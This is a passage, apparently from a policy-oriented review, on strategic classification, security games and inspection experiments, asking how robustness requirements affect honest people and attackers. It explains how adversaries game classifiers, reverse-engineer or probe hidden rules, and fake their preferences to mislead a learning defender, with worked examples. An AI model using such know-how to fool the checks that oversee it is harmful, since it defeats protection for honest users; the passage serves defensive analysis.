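Applicants spend 10 on gaming at every threshold in the table, and a higher threshold only changes which applicants spend it. A robust rule can therefore keep deception from succeeding while shifting the spending on gaming to honest people.

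The cost to good borrowers also rises faster as the cutoff gets higher. Raising it from 10 to 11 keeps out ten bad borrowers and costs the good ones 2.5. Raising it from 11 to 12 keeps out another ten but costs the good ones 7.5 more. A bank held accountable only for its bad loans has no reason to stop at 11. If it isn't sure how much it costs people to game the score, it may even choose 13 to be safe, which would turn away ten people who would have repaid.

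### The burden on honest subjects

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) named this cost the *social burden* and defined it as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be sure of acceptance, whether or not they actually incur it. For the 100 good borrowers in the example, the burden is 0.1 at a threshold of 12 and 0.225 at 13.

Milli and colleagues proved that the tradeoff is unavoidable under fairly general conditions, namely that looking like a better prospect costs something and looking like a worse one is free. Compared with the rule that would be best if nobody gamed, any rule that is more accurate once people do game also imposes a higher burden. They argue that designers should often settle between the two extremes, which here would mean a threshold between 10 and 12.

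The burden is also uneven. Milli and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores, in which Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the lending threshold therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups at every cost per point they tried. These costs were assumptions, and the data don't show how many borrowers gamed their scores.

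Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied groups with different costs of gaming. Suppose half of the applicants at each score have less spare money and time, so raising a score by one point costs them 1 instead of 0.5, and they can raise it by only one point. The bank would like a threshold of 11 for them and 12 for everyone else, but it has to publish a single number. At 12 it refuses five good borrowers from the high-cost group, and at 11 it accepts five bad borrowers from the low-cost group. With a threshold in between, it makes some of both errors.

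Hu and colleagues proved that, at every threshold worth considering, the designer wrongly accepts people only from the group that can game the classifier more easily and wrongly refuses people only from the other group.

The bank chooses 12 if bad loans cost it more than wrongful refusals, and 11 if refusals cost it more. A robustness requirement that penalizes only successful deception therefore hurts the honest applicants who are least able to game the system.

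Subsidizing those applicants can backfire. Suppose the bank has set its threshold at 11, and a subsidy then halves the high-cost group's expense to 0.5 per point. The bank can now raise its threshold to 12 without refusing any good borrower. A subsidized applicant at 10.5 now pays 0.75 instead of 0.5, and one at 11 pays 0.5 instead of nothing. Nobody in either group gains, and the bank no longer makes bad loans. Hu and colleagues showed that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off in this way.

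### Hidden and randomized rules

Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would last, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers in Germany pooled their records to try to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score.

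Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when applicants guess a hidden rule from the results of people they know. A small mistake in the guess can have large effects, because people who game a rule aim to just clear the threshold. Suppose a bank's secret threshold is 12 and everyone believes it is 11.9. Good borrowers between 10 and 11.9 raise their scores to 11.9, those between 11.9 and 12 see no need to change, and the bank refuses all 20 of them. If everyone had believed the threshold was 12.1, the bank would have refused only one.

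Secrecy can also help. If the secret threshold is 10 and everyone believes it is 9.9, the bad borrowers all fall just short. Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in error from hiding a rule the *price of opacity*, and found cases in which it was negative. But they gave conditions under which it must be positive, and found that it could be large in experiments with loan data. In those experiments, secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had less information for guessing the rule.

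Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, considered a designer who keeps changing the rule and hides the current version. Applicants respond to a weighted average of past versions, as students might look up earlier years' admission cutoffs. They proved that hiding the rule can multiply the designer's worst-case number of mistakes. In some cases the multiplier is roughly the number of different true profiles that people can disguise as the same one. In others it depends on how long applicants remember old versions, and is about 10 if they give each version 90% of the weight of the next. The proof covers only designers who don't randomize, and a typical sequence of applicants may cause far fewer mistakes than the worst one.

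A designer can also hide only part of the rule. In the simulations of *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time. A fully public robust rule was right 88.4% of the time but put a very high burden on honest subjects. When the designer left people unsure which of two possible rules applied, accuracy rose to 94.5%. With three possible rules, it reached 99.2% and the burden was very low. The data were artificial and a simple rule could separate them cleanly, so real applicants would probably be harder to sort.

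Randomizing decisions creates uncertainty even when the rule is public. The bank could announce that it will refuse everyone below 9 and accept everyone above 11, with the chance of a loan rising steadily in between. An additional point then raises an applicant's chance by at most 50 percentage points. That increase is worth at most 0.5 to the applicant and the point costs 0.5, so nobody gains by gaming. On average, the bank accepts 2.5 bad borrowers and refuses 2.5 good ones. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the total loss is 5, which is less than the 10 that good borrowers spend when the threshold is 12.

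Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, studied rules that classify people by a single score. They measured a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming it, and proved that, for simple cost functions, the best randomized rule gives nobody a reason to change their score.

However, the bank will be tempted to abandon this policy, because once nobody games, every score is truthful and the bank would make fewer errors by accepting everyone who scores 10 or above. Applicants who expect this will start gaming again. An army that checks medical vehicles faces a similar temptation once the mimics have gone. The law may also forbid a lender to treat identical applicants differently. Braverman and Garg suggest that limiting the designer to noisier information may be easier to sustain, and they give examples in which noise improves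 both accuracy and fairness.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extended the idea to rules that use many features. In its model, the designer publishes a set of rules and picks one at random for each applicant. The best mixture can't be less accurate than the best fixed rule, because always picking the same rule is one of the options. Mixing helps most when the rules are all fairly accurate but rely on different features. An applicant able to fool either of two rules may be unable to fool both, and fooling only one, for a 50% chance of success, may not be worth the effort.

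Geary and Gouk simulated gaming on three datasets. Mixtures of two decision trees were more accurate than the best single tree by up to 15 percentage points on house prices, 13 on card fraud and 8 on consumer credit. The gains depended on how hard gaming was, and they disappeared when it was very easy or very hard.

They also compared randomization with secrecy. On the card-fraud data, a hidden fixed rule at first did at least as well as the mixture. But by the time subjects had pooled 100 results, they had largely identified the hidden rule, and its accuracy had dropped below the mixture's. Partly hidden rules also lost their advantage once people could tell the candidate rules apart, which sometimes took deliberate probing. Knowing a mixture's probabilities, by contrast, doesn't help anyone predict which rule will be applied next.

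Hutton and colleagues found less benefit from randomization. Their designer learns as subjects arrive and faces the worst possible sequence of them. They proved that randomizing can help in shorter runs, but over a long enough run it can't substantially improve on the minimum number of mistakes already known for designers who don't randomize. In their setting, the designer also does better by revealing the random choice before each subject responds. If the designer hides it, the number of avoidable mistakes may keep growing in proportion to the number of subjects.

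The two results concern different opponents. Geary and Gouk model applicants from a fixed population who each act in their own interest, which seems right for ordinary borrowers. An organized attacker who watches the system and chooses what to send next is closer to the worst case that Hutton and colleagues analyze.

### Crowds and imperfect reasoning

In the models so far, each subject's costs don't depend on what others do. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) notes that if every parent buys an attic full of books, books become more expensive. Similarly, a university may not notice a few students who falsely claim to be top of their class, but it will probably investigate if dozens do.

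This affects where the bank should set the threshold. If a rush to raise scores increases the cost per point from 0.5 to 0.625, applicants will raise their scores by at most 1.6 points. A bank that ignores the rush and publishes a threshold of 12 will refuse the four good borrowers whose scores start between 10 and 10.4. Hossain and colleagues proved that people's behavior settles into a single predictable pattern if any two people's changes harm each other equally and both the costs and the harms increase in a suitably smooth, accelerating way. A designer can then learn a rule that allows for that pattern. Without those conditions, there may be several stable patterns, and the designer may not know which to expect.

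Real people also calculate less precisely than the model's applicants. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses and misjudge odds, and describes two ways a robust rule can fail. *Over-defense* means guarding against gaming that doesn't happen, and so rejecting qualified people who never thought of changing anything. *Under-defense* means missing people who change more than a calculating person would, for example because they overestimate their chances or dread rejection.

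In the bank example, suppose that only half of the applicants who could profit from gaming do it. The robust threshold of 12 then refuses ten good borrowers who left their scores alone, while a threshold of 10, which ignores gaming, accepts ten bad borrowers who gamed theirs. If fewer than half game, the robust threshold makes more mistakes. Lv and colleagues proved that accuracy falls in both kinds of failure if enough people depart from the rational response, so a designer needs to know how people actually behave as well as what would benefit them most.

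### When a defense is worthwhile

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021), Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues asked whether a rational defender would use a robust model at all. Every defense against adversarial examples that they reviewed made the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. One well-known method reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

In their game, the attacker controls some share of the inputs and decides whether to alter them. Each attempt costs *O*, a success earns *R*, and a failure brings a penalty of *F*. Attacking is worthwhile if the success rate is above

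*μ* = (*O* + *F*)/(*R* + *F*)

Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time against an ordinary model and 50% against a defended one. If *μ* is below 0.5, the attacker always attacks, since even the defended model is a good enough target. If *μ* is above 0.9, the attacker never attacks. Between these values, the attacker attacks only if the defender is likely enough to be using the ordinary model, and the two sides may reach a mixed equilibrium.

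Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such mixtures matter much in practice, because a small change by one side makes the other switch to an extreme. They expect *μ* to be close to zero, since attacks take few resources and few attackers face punishment. The attacker will then always attack, and the share of inputs that the attacker controls matters most to the defender.

If a defense lowers accuracy by *d* on ordinary inputs and raises it by *g* on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only when the share of inputs that are attacked is above *d*/(*d* + *g*). With a loss of 8 percentage points and a gain of 40, this threshold is one input in six. Using published results for a standard collection of small images, Samsinger and colleagues estimated the threshold at about 17% for one defense and 10% for another. Better defenses may have lowered these figures since 2021.

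The calculation counts every error equally, but a robustness requirement may change that. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs are attacks, and the defense in the example stops 20 that would have succeeded but adds 76 errors on honest inputs. A defender who counts all errors equally won't adopt it. If a fine makes each successful attack count five times as much as an ordinary error, the defender will adopt it. The defender then pays fewer fines, but the people who submit honest inputs face 76 more errors.

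### Adversaries who gain from the deployer's loss

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a subject's payoff is the value of the decision minus the cost of the change, and doesn't depend on the designer's loss from a wrong decision. In the earlier break-even formula, this means that *w*, the value to the adversary of each unit of the deployer's penalty, is zero. The attacker's reward in Samsinger and colleagues' game also doesn't depend on the defender's loss. This assumption is reasonable for a thief or a loan applicant, but it leaves out the adversaries whom a penalty on the deployer would encourage.

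Adding saboteurs weakens the case for a robust threshold. Suppose a few bad borrowers also want the bank to be fined for making bad loans, so that getting a loan is worth 1.5 to them instead of 1. They will now move up to 3 points, so the bank needs a threshold of 13 to keep them out. At 13 it refuses the ten good borrowers between 10 and 11, who will move at most 2 points. The threshold of 12 had separated good borrowers from bad ones only because a loan was worth the same to both. Doubling the fine would make a loan worth 2 to the saboteurs and raise the necessary threshold to 14.

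These models are even further from covering provoked harm. The people in them change only their own features, and only to win acceptance, so nobody plants signs of fraud on another customer's account to get that customer locked out. Hossain and colleagues let people hurt one another, but only as a side effect of seeking a better decision for themselves.

Some other models include hostile or unusual aims. Early work on spam filters used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues set this approach aside because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student. Hossain and colleagues mention a 2022 model by Levanon and Rosenfeld in which subjects want things other than acceptance. Researchers have also trained classifiers against opponents with known aims.

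Even then, the designer usually has to know which disguises are possible. Cohen and colleagues proved that a designer who can learn a type of rule from honest data can also learn it when people game the classifier, provided each person has a limited number of possible disguises. Without that limit, even very easy learning problems can become impossible, which is worrying when attackers keep inventing new adversarial inputs. Most of the models also assume the designer knows what subjects want and how much effort or money each change takes, and a capable adversary may lie about both.

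## Security games in which the attacker misleads the defender

Attackers can disguise their preferences by carefully choosing what to attack, much as loan applicants can disguise their features. Researchers have studied this mainly in *Stackelberg security games*, where a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender (the deployer, in the terms used so far) commits to a random schedule that covers each target with some probability. The attacker watches long enough to learn those probabilities, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

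### Random patrols

Suppose a nature reserve has a northern and a southern area, and its only ranger patrol can guard one area each night. If a poacher raids either area successfully, the reserve loses 1. The poacher gains 3 in the north, where the animals fetch more on the black market, and 1 in the south. If the patrol stops the raid, neither side gains or loses anything.

The reserve does best by guarding the north three nights in four. The poacher then expects 3 × ¼ = 0.75 from the north and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from the south. If the patrol spent less time in the north, the poacher would go there and succeed more often. If it spent more, the poacher would switch to the south, where most raids would succeed. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender, which here is the north, so the reserve loses 0.25 a night on average. The defender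 can usually ensure this by guarding that target very slightly less.

Several US agencies have used such schedules. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes ARMOR, which randomizes road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which helps schedule air marshals on international flights. The paper's own system, also called PROTECT, began scheduling Coast Guard patrols in the Port of Boston in April 2011. The evaluation compared its schedules with human-made ones, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols before and after the change. The U.S. Coast Guard reported that the patrols no longer followed predictable patterns and visited high-value infrastructure more often. These findings describe the patrols, though, and attacks on ports are probably too rare to show whether the new schedules deterred any.

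A schedule like this depends on estimates of what each target is worth to each side. For PROTECT, risk analysts estimated the economic damage and loss of life from an attack on each target, and the designers assumed as a first step that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. ARMOR and IRIS allowed the two to differ because an attacker might, for example, welcome the publicity from a failed attack. Allowing this difference requires knowing more about the attacker, and one way to learn more is to watch what the attacker does.

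### Imitating another attacker

Suppose a raid in the south is worth 1 to the poacher, but the reserve doesn't know whether a raid in the north is worth 3 or only 1. It can test this by guarding the north 60% of the time and the south 40%. A poacher who values the north at 3 expects 1.2 there and 0.6 in the south, so he goes north. One who values it at 1 expects 0.4 there and 0.6 in the south, so he goes south. The reserve can therefore learn which kind of poacher it faces from a single raid, provided that the poacher isn't trying to mislead it.

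Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, pointed out that the attacker may do better by behaving as a different type of attacker would. With payoffs that Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, used for a similar example, the deception works like this:

1. During the test, the poacher who values the north at 3 raids the south instead, giving up 0.6.
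2. The reserve concludes that both areas are worth the same to the poacher and divides the patrol's time equally between them, which is the best schedule against such a poacher.
3. The poacher then raids the north every night and succeeds half the time. This is worth 1.5 a night instead of 0.75, and the reserve's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

The raids in the north don't expose the lie, because a poacher who valued the two areas equally would be indifferent between them and might well choose the north. The poacher recovers the 0.6 on the first night after the test. The poacher would lose more in a longer test, but both papers leave this loss out of their models. Gan, Guo and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that the defender learns quickly and then uses the resulting schedule for a long time.

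The reserve could have chosen the equal split without running any test. Both areas are worth the same to the reserve, so an equal split minimizes its expected loss from the worst raid it could face. A schedule chosen this way is called a *maximin strategy*, and the defender needs to know only its own payoffs to find it.

Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that in security games, if the attacker can imitate any type, at least one of its best lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection, every best lie leads to it. The defender ends up no worse off than if it had planned for the worst from the start, but any effort it put into learning the attacker's type was wasted.

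One of these best lies is to pretend that the game is zero-sum. In terms of the earlier break-even formula, a thief who doesn't care about the deployer's losses poses as a saboteur who cares only about them. A real saboteur has no reason to lie, because maximin is already the defender's best strategy against one.

An attacker that can choose only from a short list of types can easily find the best lie by trying each one. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, removed that restriction and also went beyond security games. They proved that a follower who can invent any payoffs can still efficiently compute a set that maximizes its true payoff. Sometimes the invented payoffs leave the leader with several equally good strategies, and the follower can't control which one the leader picks. A slightly different lie then makes a single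 strategy the best, with an arbitrarily small loss to the follower. In one version of their example, the follower's payoff rises from 0.1 to 1.

The follower's basic tactic is to act as though it would respond to every leader strategy except the one it wants in whatever way hurts the leader most. This threat works only if the follower's desired outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does.

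To calculate this, the follower has to know the leader's payoffs. A published schedule of fines would give an adversary part of that information, since the fines help determine which errors a deployer most wants to avoid.

### Committing to a response in advance

Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a *policy* that sets a schedule for each type of attacker it might infer. The reserve could announce that, if a poacher appears to value the two areas equally, it will guard the north 50% of the time and the south 49%, leaving the patrol idle for the other 1%. A poacher who really valued the areas equally would then prefer the south, so the imitator has to go there too to keep up the deception. The imitator's expected payoff there is only 0.51, less than the 0.75 from being honest.

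This reply assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretense. A poacher who went on raiding the north would still earn 1.5 a night until the reserve noticed. Gan, Guo and colleagues set this possibility aside because it would reveal the manipulation, but that might take a while. A poacher who really did value the areas equally would earn only 0.01 more in the south, and a real person might easily overlook so small a difference, so raids in the north would be weak evidence of a lie.

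A good policy can leave the defender almost as well off as if attackers were honest. Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example with two equally likely types of poacher, one of which gains by imitating the other. The defender's average payoff is 0.25 if poachers are honest, 0 if they lie and the defender trusts them, and 0.2475 under the best policy, which is 99% of the payoff with honest poachers. Using one fixed schedule against both types would also prevent the manipulation, but the defender's payoff would be 0.

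In simulations, the benefit of a policy depended heavily on which attackers were possible. Gan, Guo and colleagues generated random security games and measured how much of the payoff it would get from an honest attacker the defender kept in the worst case. When the possible types included a zero-sum attacker, a defender that ignored manipulation lost much of that payoff, while the best policy sometimes kept almost all of it. When the types were purely random, a defender that ignored manipulation lost very little. Gan, Xu and colleagues likewise found that trusting a lying attacker was often nearly harmless in random games, partly because some lies help both sides. The harm grew as they added more attacker types.

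Random games may be a poor guide to security, where it is easy to believe that an attacker simply wants to do damage. However, both papers rely on theory and simulation, and neither documents a real attacker who fooled a patrol scheduler this way.

The policies can also be hard to find. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that for Stackelberg games in general, even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard. For security games with a known list of attacker types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give an efficient method, and the policy it produces never gives any type a reason to lie.

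If the defender doesn't know the list of types, it can instead randomize which of the equally attractive targets it guards slightly less, so that an imitator can't count on attacking its favorite. In the reserve, the imitator would then go north on half the nights and south on the others, for an average of 1. That is less than 1.5 but more than the 0.75 it would get by being honest, so the poacher would still lie.

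Learning from attacks is safer when the attacker can fake only a few of them. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who disguises computers on a network and learns which ones attackers prefer. It proves that the defender can still learn those preferences approximately if the attacker corrupts a small enough share of the data. With five features per computer and every computer drawing at least 5% of attacks, the paper's formula allows only about one faked attack in 4,000 for estimates accurate to within roughly 30%, even in a favorable setup. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the method may tolerate much more in practice. However, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker patient enough to fake every attack the defender sees.

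### Probing a passenger profile

A defender that never learns from attacks has a different weakness, because the attacker can learn about the defender. In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed a system called CAPS, which compared airline passengers with a secret profile and flagged for closer inspection those who seemed most dangerous. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that a terrorist group could defeat the system without seeing the profile, since passengers can usually tell when they have been singled out. The group could send members on flights unarmed, find one whom the system doesn't flag, and give that person the weapon for a later flight.

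Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that an airport can closely inspect 8% of passengers, that close inspection catches 75% of armed terrorists and that ordinary screening catches 25%. If the airport picks the 8% at random, it catches 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of armed terrorists. If it instead picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a terrorist who is certain not to fit the profile has only a 2% chance of close inspection, and the airport catches 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26% of such terrorists.

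The profile works very well against terrorists who don't probe it. If it flags half of them, the airport catches 51%. It beats random selection unless its chance of flagging the attacker falls below 6%. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's simulations, the chance fell that low after about four trips without a flag, and after six the profile was useless. A more accurate profile barely changed the result, because the group needs to find only one member who gets through.

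Attackers can't probe random selection in this way, because getting through one trip without a search doesn't help them predict whether they will be searched on the next. The searches still have to be frequent enough to deter them, as with the checks on medical vehicles discussed earlier, and a rate of 8% may be too low.

There is some evidence that terrorists do probe. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite *Newsweek* reports that the hijackers of September 11, 2001, had practiced on the same flights they later took over, to make sure they raised no suspicion.

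Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can also deter terrorists. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person. Flagged passengers get close inspection, which stops 85% of attacks, and the rest get ordinary screening, which stops 20%. Without probing, the chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so the terrorist attacks. With probing, a terrorist who is flagged learns that the chance is 15% and gives up. One who is not flagged attacks and succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

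This result depends on group size. If the same terrorist had one accomplice, and the profile flagged the two independently, the chance that at least one got through a trial flight would be 64%. The chance of a successful attack would then be 51%, higher than without probing. Martonosi and Barnett say that one can also construct examples like theirs for several terrorists. They also doubt that groups have an unlimited supply of members whom the authorities can't connect with one another. Both objections seem reasonable for small terrorist cells, but they are much weaker for software, where an attacker may be able to open thousands of accounts and test each one for almost nothing.

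### Attackers who make mistakes

In the models of imitation, attackers calculate perfectly. PROTECT instead used a *quantal response* model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones. An and colleagues believed this was the first use of such a model in a real security system.

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested how much a defender placing decoys on a computer network gains by planning for an error-prone attacker instead of a perfect one. They simulated two networks with real software vulnerabilities and tested each with two versions of a standard scale for rating how serious a vulnerability is. The plans for an error-prone attacker did better in all 144 comparisons, including those in which the defender had misjudged how error-prone the attacker was.

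The gains were often small. In the larger network with the newer ratings, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, while the defender lost about 77 under either plan. With the older ratings in the same network, the defender's predicted loss under the plan for a perfect attacker was about 63, but the actual loss was about 80.

Most of the difference arose because the standard solution often leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets and assumes it will choose the one that is best for the defender. An attacker who makes even slight errors spreads its attacks across all those targets. Planning for errors did slightly worse than the standard solution, by 0.12 to 0.24, against attackers who usually or always attacked the single target that looked best to them.

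In these simulations, the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker, and only the defender uses deception. The results therefore support planning for the attacker's mistakes, but they don't show that such a plan would work against an attacker who fakes its preferences. Allowing for mistakes could even help such an attacker, because the defender may dismiss an attack that doesn't fit the faked preferences as an error.

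*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes adjusting decoy placement based on what defenders learn from attackers' behavior as a promising research direction.

### Requirements to update after an attack

If a regulator requires deployers to update their systems after every successful attack, the effect depends on what the update changes and whether the attacker can predict the change.

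Suppose a rule requires the reserve to spend each night guarding whichever area poachers last raided successfully. The poacher raids the south and gains 1. The patrol moves there, so the next night the poacher takes 3 from the unguarded north. The patrol then moves north, and the poacher returns to the south. The poacher averages 2 a night and never meets a ranger, while the reserve loses 1 a night instead of 0.25. A milder rule can fail in the same way. If a successful raid in the south raised coverage there only to 80%, the poacher could still expect 2.4 from the north the next night.

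A requirement to fix known flaws is much less open to manipulation than a requirement to move guards or change which signals a system trusts. If an airport's metal detectors miss plastic explosives, replacing the detectors makes attacks harder for everyone who might carry explosives, and the airport doesn't have to guess what the last attacker wanted. Martonosi and Barnett found that improvements of this kind may also be worth more. Under their rough guesses about current screening, stopping 5 percentage points more attackers at the basic stage does as much good as flagging 17 points more of them for closer inspection.

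Retraining a classifier can both repair a weakness and help the attacker. After the attack by the false medical convoy, the army might teach its system to recognize that particular forgery, but the retrained system might also trust medical signals less in general. The enemy would then have made the army more likely to fire on a real ambulance, while losing only a single convoy. If the enemy wants to provoke such harm, that could be the main purpose of the attack, and a rule that required retraining after every deception would make the army's reaction easier to predict.

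It would probably be safer to require an investigation after every successful attack and repair of any flaw found, without requiring a change in coverage or thresholds. Where a deployer does adjust these in response to attacks, an update that looks sensible after one attack may be the one the attacker wanted. The counter-policy of Gan, Guo and colleagues suggests that a regulator should therefore examine the whole adjustment procedure and consider how an attacker who knew the procedure would act.

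If a deployer can't find a procedure that passes this test, it can fall back on a maximin schedule. In the reserve, this schedule loses 0.25 a night more than learning from an honest poacher would, but no poacher can make the result worse by lying. The schedule has to stay random from night to night, because a fixed rota would be as easy to probe as the passenger profile.

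## Laboratory experiments on inspectors and classifiers

Most of the models so far assume that adversaries and deployers calculate well. Experimenters have tested some of these models' predictions on people playing for small sums of money, and related ideas on image classifiers attacked by software.

### The inspection game

The experiments with people use the *inspection game*, in which one player, the offender, decides whether to break a rule and another, the inspector, decides whether to pay for a check. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The offender represents the adversary, and the inspector represents the deployer.

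Suppose an offender gains *G* by breaking the rule but pays a fine *F*, larger than *G*, if caught. A check costs the inspector *K*, and catching an offender earns the inspector *R*, larger than *K*. As in the earlier game of true and false signs, the equilibrium is mixed, with both players choosing unpredictably.

Let *x* be the chance of a check and *y* the chance of an offense. Offending is worth *G* − *xF* on average, and checking is worth *yR* − *K*. In equilibrium, each player's two options are equally good, which gives

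*x* = *G*/*F* and *y* = *K*/*R*

The formula for offending doesn't include the fine, so doubling the fine leaves the number of offenses unchanged. Inspectors respond by halving their checks, which cancels the extra deterrence. A higher reward for inspectors reduces offending without changing the number of checks. The political scientist George Tsebelis reached the conclusion about fines in a 1990 article, *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*.

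A robustness requirement changes the inspector's payoffs, not the offender's. With *K* = 5 and *R* = 10, half of the potential offenders offend. If a regulator fines the inspector 5 for every offense that goes unchecked, checking becomes more attractive and offending falls to 5/(10 + 5), or 33%. If the regulator instead fines the inspector 5 for every honest person it checks, offending rises to (5 + 5)/(10 + 5), or 67%. Fines of the same size can therefore reduce or increase deception, depending on which error the regulator penalizes.

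### When the inspector moves first

These results change if the inspector can announce a rate of checking and stick to it. Suppose *G* = 5 and *F* = 25, so people offend only if the chance of a check is below 20%. The inspector loses 5 for each check and 5 for each missed offense.

If the inspector checks slightly more than 20% of the time, nobody offends, and the inspector loses about 1 on average, the cost of the checks. If it checks slightly less than 20% of the time, everybody offends, and it catches one offender in five. With a reward of 10 per catch, the inspector's average payoff is then 0.2 × (10 − 5) − 0.8 × 5 = −3, so it prefers to deter. With a reward of 25, the average payoff is 0.2 × (25 − 5) − 0.8 × 5 = 0, which is better than losing 1, so the inspector does best by letting everybody offend.

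Raising the reward therefore increases offending from 0% to 100%. When both sides move at the same time, the same change reduces offending from 33% to 17%.

The order of moves matters because an inspector who moves at the same time as the offender can only respond to the level of offending, and a better-paid inspector finds checking worthwhile at a lower level. An inspector who moves first effectively chooses the level of offending, and may want some offending if it earns money from catching offenders. In reality, people's temptations differ, so offending would probably rise gradually instead of jumping.

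A bank could create this problem by paying a contractor for each fraud its filter catches, but not by fining the contractor for each fraud it misses. A larger fine gives the contractor less reason to let people offend and doesn't change the cost of deterring them. In this simple model, a penalty for missed deception never increases offending, whichever side moves first, although a small penalty may not reduce it.

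### Stealing in Leipzig

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the version with simultaneous moves on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds with randomly changing partners.

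In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could spend 5 points to check and earned 10 for uncovering a theft. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions started with the low penalty and others with the high one.

In theory, the higher penalty should have reduced inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. The ranges in this table cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

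| | Predicted | Sessions starting with the low penalty | Sessions starting with the high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Thieves also stole less, although the theory predicts no change in theft. Rauhut's (2006) slides on the experiment, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, report a regression in which the high penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

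Both groups also earned less than they could have. At the low penalty, inspectors checked so seldom that a theft brought an average profit of roughly 1 to 2 points, yet people passed up about a third of their chances to steal. At the high penalty, a theft lost roughly 3 to 9 points on average, yet people still stole at least a third of the time. A successful theft was worth only 50 euro cents and an inspector's reward only 20, so some participants may not have thought very hard.

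Rauhut and Junker used simulations to explore what kind of imperfect reasoning could produce these results. Their simulated players remembered how often they had met thieves or inspectors and chose the action that would have earned the most against that average. When the players did this without error, theft and inspection fluctuated around the levels the theory predicts. When Rauhut and Junker added random noise to the players' decisions, higher penalties began to reduce theft. A mixture of about half calculation and half noise matched the human data fairly well. When they added noise only to the players' estimates of what others would do, no amount of it matched the data.

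This is evidence that imperfect reasoning *could* explain why the penalty deterred theft, but Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the result depends on the type of noise. They also chose the amount of noise to fit the data they were explaining.

The results for simulated players without noise are perhaps more worrying for anyone defending an AI system. These players didn't know their opponents' payoffs or do any clever reasoning about them. They only kept accurate records over 1,000 rounds and acted on them, which attack software could easily do. Human participants learn slowly in these situations, according to *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009). A penalty that deters human fraudsters might therefore lose some of its effect once they automate their attempts, if the deployer also relaxes its checks in response to the penalty.

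### Paying inspectors and announcing penalties

A robustness requirement is closer to a change in the inspector's incentives. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested such a change with 200 participants in a similar game of theft. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted. They also increased the rate of inspection, which should not change under the theory.

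People in these experiments respond to both their own incentives and their opponents' incentives. This mostly helps a regulator who wants deployers to catch more deception, because the direct effect on the deployer and the indirect effect on the adversary both reduce successful deception. The extra checks still cost money, and honest people have to go through them.

In the theft experiments, everyone knew the penalty and learned about inspection from experience. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked what people infer about inspection from the penalty alone. They put 675 online participants into groups of three, in which one person could take about €9 intended for the German Red Cross. That person knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. Another member of the group had set that chance between 25% and 85%, and higher chances cost more.

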